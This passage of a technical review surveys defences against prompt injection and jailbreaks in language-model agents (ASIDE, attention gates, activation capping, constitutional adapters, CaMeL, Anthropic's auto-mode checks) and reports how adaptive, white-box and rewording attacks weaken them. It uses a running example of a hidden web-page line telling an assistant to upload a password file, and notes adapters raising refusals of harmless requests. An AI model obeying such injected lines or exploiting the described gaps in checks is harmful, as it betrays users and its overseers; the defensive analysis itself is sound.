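ASIDE also reduced the success of fixed injection attacks, although the models had not been trained on any. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on BIPIA-text, a benchmark with malicious commands in emails, web pages and tables, and from 15.3% to 8.8% on its coding counterpart. On StruQ, where the injected instruction is to print "hacked", the rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1% when the injection came after the data, and from 45% to 36% in an out-of-domain version with injections both before and after the data.

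Most of the drop in the average out-of-domain attack success rate came from two of the six models. The rate fell from 45.3% to 7.6% for Qwen3 8B and from 24.3% to 10.8% for Mistral 7B, but the other four models averaged 50% before and 49% after. On BIPIA-text, however, all six models improved.

One experiment links the rotation directly to behaviour. When the researchers gave only the injected tokens in a trained ASIDE model their instruction embeddings, the model followed the injection almost twice as often, even though the words and their position were the same.

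### Why ASIDE does not escape the theorem

Pant and colleagues name ASIDE as an early example of a separation to which their theorem wouldn't apply. But their criteria require a label that persists through every layer and that attention can't alter, and ASIDE applies its rotation only once, before the first layer.

At that point the separation is complete. In practice, no rotated embedding coincides with an unrotated one, so the total variation distance is 1 and the provenance error is 0. Then the first attention layer forms its usual sum. If *e<sub>j</sub>* is the embedding of the token at position *j* and *R* is the rotation, the sum is, slightly simplified,

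$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \in T} a_{ij}\, e_j W \;+\; \sum_{j \in U} a_{ij}\, e_j R\, W$$

The model must still give the page some attention weight, so later layers receive a single vector that mixes the page with the instructions. Whether the model follows a rotated command depends on how it learned to treat rotated text from a finite set of training examples. ASIDE therefore removes uncertainty about the source of text at the input, but page text still influences the model's decision, and training can't cover every encoding.

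Measurements inside the models are consistent with this. Zverev and colleagues trained a probe to detect the concept "this is an instruction" in Llama 3.1 8B. The concept was active on 39% of injected tokens in the ordinary model and on 15% in the ASIDE version, so the ASIDE version still represented some of the injected text as instructions.

### Role signals inside the layers

When text is labeled as instructions or data only at the input, the distinction can become harder to detect in later layers. In the ISE models, a probe separated instructions from data perfectly at the start of the network, but in later layers it did hardly better than in an ordinary model. ASIDE kept the strongest separation throughout the network.

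Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, add the label again at every layer. Their method, AIR, learns a vector *s* for each layer ℓ and privilege level *k*, and adds it to the activation of every token at that level:

$$h'_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + s_{\ell,k}$$

For Llama 3.1 8B with three levels, this takes 33 × 3 × 4,096 = 405,504 extra numbers, about 0.005% of the model.

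AIR was tested on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, against attacks that used the model's own gradients to compute text that would make it obey an injection. AIR's attack success rate was between 1.6 and 9.2 times lower than that of earlier methods, which mark roles with delimiters or with ISE. In these experiments the system prompt and the user's instructions shared one level, so AIR gave the model no signal about which to follow when they conflicted.

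Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, act on attention itself. They freeze the model's weights and assign every token to one of three channels: trusted, untrusted or template (the role tags). Each attention head then learns gates between 0 and 1 that scale the attention from one channel to another. If *g<sub>ij</sub>* is the gate that applies to positions *i* and *j*, the new weight is

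$$\tilde a_{ij} = \frac{g_{ij}\,a_{ij}}{\sum_{m \le i} g_{im}\,a_{im}}$$

Suppose an attention head divides its attention equally between the user's request and the hidden line. With a gate of 1 for the request and 0.1 for the line, the weights change from 0.5 each to 0.5/0.55 and 0.05/0.55, or about 0.91 and 0.09. Another head can leave its gate open, so the model can still read the page. The method needs 18,432 learned parameters for gpt-oss-20b and 46,080 for Llama 3.3 70B, while Meta-SecAlign's adapter for the same Llama model has 349 million.

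Shilov and colleagues applied Ye and colleagues' role probes to gpt-oss-20b and found that the gates lowered the Userness of injected text, which is what a defence against role confusion should do. The probes also identified tool output much more accurately. Part of that improvement is expected, because the researchers fitted new probes to a model that now received the correct channel for every tool token. Even so, the probe results are more direct evidence of better role perception than a lower attack success rate is.

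However, the gates made the model worse at reporting attacks. When asked to summarise emails and flag any injected instructions, gpt-oss-20b flagged 11.0% of injections without the gates and 3.1% with them. A minority of heads had learned to shift attention towards untrusted text, and with only those heads' gates switched on, the model flagged 28.2%. An assistant that ignores the hidden line without reporting it protects the password file but doesn't warn the user that the page is malicious.

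### Adaptive attackers, agents and longer conversations

Shilov and colleagues attacked the gated models with RL-Hammer, a tool from the PIPETTE comparison that trains a small language model to write injections. An attack counts as successful if the target's first tool call is the one the attacker wanted. The table gives the success rate of the best of several trained attackers.

| Model | No added defence | SecAlign training | Gates |
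|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

In the same test, the best attacker succeeded 36% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

The reported rates may overstate how well the gates resist attacks. The attacker trained against gated gpt-oss-20b succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, so it rarely received a reward to learn from. Attacks developed against the SecAlign version worked better on the gated model than attacks developed against the gated model itself, so the search clearly missed the gated model's worst weaknesses.

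White-box attackers did much better. Shilov and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to refine an attack on the gates over 50 rounds. This attack needed about three times as much computation to break half of the test cases against the gated gpt-oss-20b as against the other two versions, which is a modest obstacle for a well-funded attacker.

The same study is the first to test ASIDE in an agent with more than 13 billion parameters, and three of its authors had also worked on ASIDE. In single exchanges, ASIDE worked well on gpt-oss-20b, reducing the share of SEP probes in the data that the model obeyed from 71.3% to 8.7%. As an agent, though, the ASIDE version completed 9 of 95 harmless AgentDojo tasks, compared with 60 for the original model. On 79 tasks it never obtained a tool's output. In one of these, it wrote that it was fetching the user's to-do list and then stopped. Its attack success rate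 of 0% on AgentDojo is therefore not evidence that it is secure.

The training examples contained no tool use, but this alone can't explain the collapse. When the researchers trained a low-rank adapter on the same examples without the rotation, the model completed 64% of the harmless tasks, compared with 8% with the rotation. Much of the damage seems to come from how the weights adapted to rotated text, since the ASIDE version often failed before it had read any rotated text. Training on conversations with tool calls might fix this, but the study didn't test it.

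Gates preserved tool use better, though unevenly. On AgentDojo, they reduced the attack success rate against Llama 3.3 70B from 23.1% to 0.9%, and the model completed slightly more harmless tasks than before. On a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, they reduced the attack success rate from 18.5% to 1.4%, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 33.7% to 18.3%. Meta-SecAlign completed 41.7% of those tasks with an attack success rate of 5.4%, so a company might reasonably prefer it for similar tasks if attackers can't adapt to the defense.

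The evidence on longer conversations concerns usefulness. Shilov and colleagues wrote 100 three-turn conversations. Each turn set a new task, and one turn included untrusted data. The original Llama completed 97–100% of the tasks at every turn, and the gated version came close. Meta-SecAlign's completion rate fell as low as 43%. In one conversation, it was asked for a video title in the first turn, then answered later questions about programming and accountancy with more video titles. Both defences were trained on the same kind of single-turn data, but the gates can only redistribute attention between channels, so they have fewer ways to learn such shortcuts.

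None of these studies tests an attack spread over several turns, and Zverev and colleagues deliberately limited ASIDE to single exchanges. This matters for the gates because they assign the model's own output to the trusted channel. If the model copies part of a malicious command into its summary or reasoning, the copy will count as trusted text from then on.

The largest model in this work is Llama 3.3 70B, and only the gates have results at that size. The gates require standard attention, so they can't be added directly to models that use linear attention, a variant that uses less compute and doesn't calculate a separate weight for each pair of tokens.

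### What a hard barrier would cost

Gates weaken attention to untrusted text but never block it completely. Pant and colleagues exclude models that enforce the separation by construction from their theorem, and they describe two ways to do this inside the model. Typed attention gives each position a fixed type and sets the attention weights between certain types to exactly zero. Separate encoders process trusted and untrusted text in different networks that exchange information only through a restricted interface. Leaving permissions to software outside the model would also qualify. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, published in June 2026, still lists typed context regions and provenance-aware attention as research directions.

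An experiment by Shilov and colleagues indicates how much blocking attention to untrusted text would reduce task completion. Instead of training gates, they weakened attention to untrusted text by the same factor in every head of gpt-oss-20b. The first column of the table gives the approximate remaining weight relative to trusted text, before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. Completion rates are for tasks under attack.

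| Weight left on untrusted text | AgentDojo, completed | AgentDojo, attacks succeeded | AgentDyn, completed | AgentDyn, attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 53.6% | 23.8% | 47.3% | 38.2% |
| 24% | 60.8% | 11.1% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| 9% | 50.8% | 1.5% | 31.6% | 5.0% |
| 4% | 22.6% | under 0.4% | 2.7% | under 0.4% |

Moderately reducing the weight improved both security and usefulness, because the model was distracted less often, but the agent stopped working as the weight approached zero. Learned gates did better because they weaken the heads selectively. With them, the agent completed 59.6% of AgentDojo tasks, and 1.1% of attacks succeeded. A model trained from the start with typed attention might cope better than one that loses most of its access to the page after training, so these results suggest a risk but don't estimate how well such a model would perform.

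The difficulty with typed attention is that a transformer writes its summary and decides on its tool calls from the same position, the last token. Masking the page from that position prevents both the attack and the summary. Pant and colleagues note that a model would be useless if its control-relevant positions could not attend to untrusted text. A workable design would need one part that reads the page and writes text, and another that authorises actions without seeing the page.

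The mask would also have to block indirect influence. If the summary draws on the page and a later decision draws on the summary, the page has influenced the decision. The summary and everything the model derives from it would therefore have to count as untrusted too. Over a long task, less and less of the conversation could affect what the agent does.

Separate encoders could preserve some of this influence in a controlled form. Suppose the user asks the assistant to book the cheapest of eight flights on a page. A reader network could process the page and return only a number from 1 to 8, and a controller that never sees the page could make the booking. A malicious page could still cause the controller to book the wrong flight, but it couldn't trigger a file upload, because the reader can only return a flight number. However, someone would have to design an interface for each kind of task,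 and a free-text interface would bring the original problem back.

Some legitimate tasks don't fit such a scheme. In the AgentDojo task where ASIDE stopped early, the user asks the assistant to do everything on a to-do list stored on a web page. The user has given the page some authority, which a strict barrier can't represent. Installing software from a project's instructions raises the same problem. Shilov and colleagues therefore limit their method to content that the user wants the model to read as data.

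Even perfectly separating web pages from instructions would do little against jailbreaks. The model has to read a user's request to decide whether to refuse it, so the attacker controls the text that influences that decision. If someone writes a harmful request in base64, the system would still treat it as a trusted instruction, and whether the model recognises the harm would still depend on training.

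## Safeguards that act while the model runs

A developer can also protect a model after training, without changing how it learned or how it represents its input. These safeguards range from adjusting activations inside the model to blocking actions in the software around it.

### Capping drift from the assistant persona

After pre-training, a model can continue text in the voice of almost any character. Later training makes it answer as a helpful assistant by default, and many jailbreaks are meant to undo this by giving the model a character who would comply. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for a direction in activation space that measures how far a model has moved from its default persona.

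To find an "assistant axis", researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 240 questions as themselves and as 275 characters, such as a reviewer, a bard and a ghost. They averaged the activations over the responses to get a vector for each character and one for the default assistant. The assistant axis *v* is the default vector minus the average character vector. The dot product of an activation with *v* measures how assistant-like the model is at that point, and a falling value over a conversation indicates drift.

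In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, coding and writing tasks kept the models near the assistant end. Users who were emotionally vulnerable or who pressed a model about its own consciousness moved it far from that end, although they were not attacking it. The latest user message predicted the model's position well (*R*² between 0.53 and 0.77) but poorly predicted the change from its previous reply (*R*² of 0.10).

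Models that had drifted were also more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But distance from the assistant isn't harmful in itself. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from it, and the demon complied more often.

Activation capping stops the value from falling below a chosen minimum τ. If *v* has length 1, the rule at each capped layer is

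$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\bigl(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\bigr)$$

Suppose *v* is (1, 0), τ is 2 and the activation is (0.5, 3). The dot product is 0.5, which is 1.5 below τ, so the rule changes the activation to (2, 3). An activation of (2.6, 3) stays the same because its dot product is already above τ. Unlike ordinary activation steering, capping changes nothing while the model is in its normal range.

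Lu and colleagues applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful responses to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But they chose the layers and the cap by comparing many settings on these same tests, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic. Without the cap, the jailbreaks succeeded 65–89% of the time on the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave 26–35% of them working.

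The benchmarks also don't measure role-play, which a stable model should still do when a user legitimately asks for it. In one encouraging example, capped Qwen still played a corrupt information broker but steered the user towards legal alternatives. Capping would probably do little for the web-page assistant, because it can obey the hidden line while in its ordinary persona if it mistakes the line for its user's request.

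### Constitutional adapters

Capping holds a model to its existing persona, while Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, add a small trained component that encodes a set of written principles. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations in which an AI follows Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. They made a control set the same way from a handbook on careful work that contains no ethical values. Neither set includes a jailbreak or a harmful request.

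They trained one low-rank adapter on each set and subtracted the control from the other. If *B<sub>C</sub>A<sub>C</sub>* is the correction learned from the constitution and *B<sub>K</sub>A<sub>K</sub>* the one learned from the control set, the weights become

$$W' = W + \alpha\,(B_C A_C - B_K A_K)$$

The subtraction removes changes that come from training on synthetic text of any kind. These changes can be harmful, since the control adapter alone made the model easier to jailbreak. The number α sets the strength, and the provider can change it while the model is in use, for example by raising it for a user who keeps trying to jailbreak the model.

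On Qwen3.5-4B, the constitutional adapter alone raised the failure rate of multi-turn jailbreaks by about 15 percentage points, and the subtracted version raised it by about 30. A system prompt with safety instructions worked about as well as the adapters against fixed jailbreaks in short prompts. But when Lowet and Kurzeja put long passages from old books between the instructions and the attack, the prompted model did worse than one with no defence. The adapter kept working because it acts on every token, so its effect doesn't depend on the model attending to earlier instructions.

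The adapter increased refusals of harmless requests by 10–18 percentage points at the standard strength, and lowered scores in coding and tool use. The largest model tested has eight billion parameters. None of the tests involved prompt injection through a tool or an attacker who could optimise against the adapter.

### When a model resists steering

A model may also recover from interference on its own. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) interfered with models by steering their activations towards an unrelated topic at every generated token. They found the steering vectors with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

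In one case, researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying, wrote that it had made a mistake, and returned to probability, although the steering continued. The model restarted in 7.4% of steered responses, and the restart improved the answer in about half of those, or 3.8% of the total. Four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did so less than 1% of the time. None of the models restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. The study covered only five models from two families, too few to show whether size, architecture or training explains the difference.

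Reading its own off-topic text is enough to make the large model restart, which suggests that its restarts under steering are a response to the text rather than to the change in its activations. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model with steering switched off. It restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts succeeded. Under steering, it restarted in 2–3% of cases.

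Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. The table gives relevance scores for text that the model wrote under continued steering.

| What came before the scored text | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of matching length | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

Recent on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism. Setting 26 features associated with restarts to zero lowered the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while setting random features to zero did not lower it.

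Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised successful recoveries to 14.8%. This defence is limited because the model recovers only after producing the wrong output. An essay can recover from a bad first paragraph, but if the wrong output is a command to upload the password file, the software may have run it before the model corrects itself. An injected command can also fit the task so well that there is no off-topic text for the model to notice.

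### Why steering results don't carry over to prompts

There is a more general reason not to read resistance to steering as resistance to attacks in text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost surely puts a model into an internal state that no prompt can produce. If *r̃<sub>i</sub>* is a steered activation at position *i* and *r′<sub>k</sub>* is the activation that some prompt produces at position *k* without steering, then

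$$\Pr(\tilde r_i = r'_k) = 0$$

Only finitely many prompts fit in a context window, so they produce finitely many points in the continuous space of activations. Adding a vector to one of those points almost never gives exactly another. The proof extends this to vectors computed from the model's own activations, which is the usual way to make them. Even if someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the next token's activations will differ.

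This means that a developer who switches off a model's refusals through steering hasn't shown that a prompt could do the same. The result doesn't rule out such a prompt either, because it concerns exact equality between activations, and an attacker needs only the same decision, which many different activations can produce. At one point the paper claims that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. Developers therefore need to test resistance to steering and resistance to prompts separately.

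Wording can also undermine steering when a developer uses it as a safeguard. Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, steered five models with up to 30 billion parameters towards particular answers to yes-or-no questions about personality. They then searched for synonyms, misspellings and substituted words that weakened the effect while keeping the question's meaning close to the original. For each reworded question *x′*, they compared the model with and without the steering vector:

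$$\Delta \mathrm{LD}(x') = \mathrm{LD}_{\text{steered}}(x') - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{unsteered}}(x')$$

LD is the score of the intended answer minus the score of the other one. When LD is positive, steering still pushes in the right direction. The share of questions with a positive LD dropped by up to 64%. An automated method for choosing the best layer to steer was also unreliable, because rewording the training questions shifted its choice by as many as 17 layers.

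Le and Le's headline figures on confidence are less informative. The steered model's probability for the intended answer typically fell to about 0.25, but the search stopped as soon as that probability went below 0.3, so a successful attack would usually end near there. In some cases, steering had little effect even before the attack. On questions about conscientiousness, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave the intended answer a probability of 0.94 both without steering and with one kind of steering. Rewording then lowered the steered model's probability to 0.14, and much of that fall must reflect the model's own sensitivity to wording. Le and Le did not test capping or constitutional adapters, so how well those withstand adversarial rewording has yet to be measured.

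### Longer reasoning

Models that reason before answering can spend more tokens on a hard case. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* reported that o1-preview and o1-mini resisted many attacks better when they reasoned for longer, but that this helped little against harmful requests. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They cut the reasoning off at a fixed number of tokens, or added "Wait" if the model finished early.

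Longer reasoning helped when the prompt contained a rule to apply. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with 100 reasoning tokens and about 75% with 16,000. With longer reasoning, it also kept a secret contained in its system prompt about 80% of the time, up from 60%. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement against injections to the prompts, which explicitly told the models not to follow instructions in the data. Harmful requests require the model to judge the content, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them however long it reasoned.

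Some researchers also argue that long reasoning creates risks. Each extra token is another chance to produce something harmful, so the risk accumulates as it does over repeated attacks. If the risk is 0.001% per token, it reaches 0.1% after 100 tokens and about 15% after 16,000. The argument matters most when outsiders can read the reasoning, since a secret that appears there has already leaked. It is less convincing for prompt injection, where a model may repeat a malicious instruction in its reasoning and still reject it.

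Hiding the reasoning doesn't help if the model can call tools while it reasons. In a simulation, Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls every time with a budget of 100 tokens but only about 87% of the time with 8,000. Part of the drop may reflect how little a model can do in 100 tokens. The models in this experiment also had no built-in ability to call tools.

Anthropic tested newer models with real tools. The table gives the share of injection attempts that succeeded with and without reasoning, before any additional safeguards.

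| Model | Coding, with / without | Computer use, with / without | Browser, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% / 17.44% | 7.14% / 6.21% | 31.5% / 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 0.29% | 2.25% / 6.04% | 0.93% / 1.01% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% / 0.41% | 0.54% / 0.39% | 3.70% / 4.30% |

Reasoning cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 by more than half in coding but nearly doubled it in the browser. It made little difference for Opus 5 in any setting. Grok 4.1 Fast resisted multi-turn attacks far better with reasoning on. Developers therefore cannot rely on longer reasoning as a general safeguard, and forged-reasoning attacks show that attackers can target the reasoning itself.

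### Rules that the model cannot change

All the safeguards so far leave the decision to upload the file with a model that has read the attacker's text. CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, takes that decision away from it. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It uses two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program one step at a time. When the user asks for a summary of the web page, the system works as follows:

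1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the page. It writes a short program that fetches the page, has a second model summarise it, and shows the summary to the user.
2. The interpreter fetches the page and records that its text came from an untrusted source.
3. The second model reads the page, including the hidden line about the password file. It has no tools, so even if it obeys the line, it can only return text.
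4. The interpreter marks the returned text as derived from the page and shows it to the user.

No step in the program opens the password file, and nothing on the page can add such a step. This holds whether the hidden line is in English or base64, and however much it sounds like the user. Pant and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply, because the permission to act comes from outside the model.

Fixing the program in advance prevents an attacker from adding actions, but the attacker can still change data that an action takes from the page. For example, if the user asks the assistant to send a report to the contact address on the page, the attacker can change that address. The interpreter therefore tracks where every value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. The policy might require the user's approval before a private file goes to an address from an untrusted source.

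FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, relies on the same kind of tracking but lets the planner choose each step as it goes. Every piece of data has labels for how trustworthy it is and who may see it. With 1 for trusted and 0 for untrusted, anything computed from several inputs gets the lowest label among them:

$$\text{trust}(y) = \min_i\; \text{trust}(x_i)$$

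The system can store the web page in a variable that the planner passes along without reading. If the planner does read the page, its context becomes untrusted and the policy blocks consequential actions such as uploads.

These restrictions make the system somewhat less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. This loss of seven percentage points would fail the earlier example requirement, which allows two. Such a design struggles most with tasks where the user wants outside text to determine the actions, as with the to-do list on a web page. The system can ask the user to approve each action, but people who see many requests may start approving them without reading them.

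The guarantee is also limited to what the policies cover. The hidden line can still make the second model write a false summary, perhaps one that tells the user to type a password into a fake site. Because the planner reads the user's message, the design offers little protection when the user is the attacker.

### A stable model and a contained one

CaMeL keeps the password file safe even if the model that reads the page has no interpretive stability. The protection comes from the system, so the same model would be vulnerable again in an agent with direct access to tools. When a company publishes one number for a product that combines a model with other safeguards, it is easy to miss the difference between the model's stability and the system's security.

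Anthropic's browser test covers 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. It reports results separately for two runs, the first without safeguards and the second in auto mode, which adds two checks. One inspects incoming content for injected instructions before the model acts on it, and the other blocks tool calls that look dangerous. The table shows results with reasoning switched on.

| Model | Attempts succeeded, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Attempts succeeded, auto mode | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
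|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% | 1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 0% | 0 |

Opus 5 alone failed in 3.7% of attempts and at least once in 8.5% of the scenarios. With auto mode on, it failed in none. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* explains that this result depends on the added software, although its headline credits the model. The table supports that explanation, since Mythos 5 was far easier to attack than Opus 5 when each ran alone, yet both scored zero in auto mode. A developer who builds a browsing agent on one of these models without similar checks should expect results closer to those in the first two columns.

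If the scenarios count as independent trials, a result of zero in 129 is still consistent with a true rate of about 2.3%, above the 1% limit in the example requirement. Anthropic doesn't report whether the attackers could practise against the two checks, and an attacker who knows how the checks work might do better.

Unlike CaMeL's interpreter, the checks judge whether content or an action looks dangerous, so they can be wrong, and clever wording may fool them too. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both independently. Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but 10% if they missed the same attacks. A command to forward an ordinary-looking email to a plausible address might pass both, because neither the text nor the action looks dangerous.

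Results from other settings suggest that the second check matters a great deal. In the coding test, Anthropic reports that the check on incoming content alone reduced the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4 out of 40 for Opus 5 and from 23 to 15 for Opus 4.8, but the number rose from 8 to 11 for Mythos 5. In the computer-use test, Opus 4.8 had 8 broken scenarios out of 14 with the same kind of check and 7 without it. These small increases could be due to chance, but a check on incoming content clearly doesn't achieve the browser result by itself.

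Safeguards have also improved quickly. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the safeguards of the time, and 1.4% with improved ones. Safeguards gave weaker protection on graphical interfaces. VentureBeat reports that attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios in Anthropic's later computer-use test, so the difference may be only three scenarios.

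Containment works best when the harm requires an action, such as uploading a file, because software can block the action before it happens. In a jailbreak, the harmful output is the text itself. Rules about tool calls cannot stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a drug, so the system has to judge what the text means, usually with another model that an attacker can also try to mislead.
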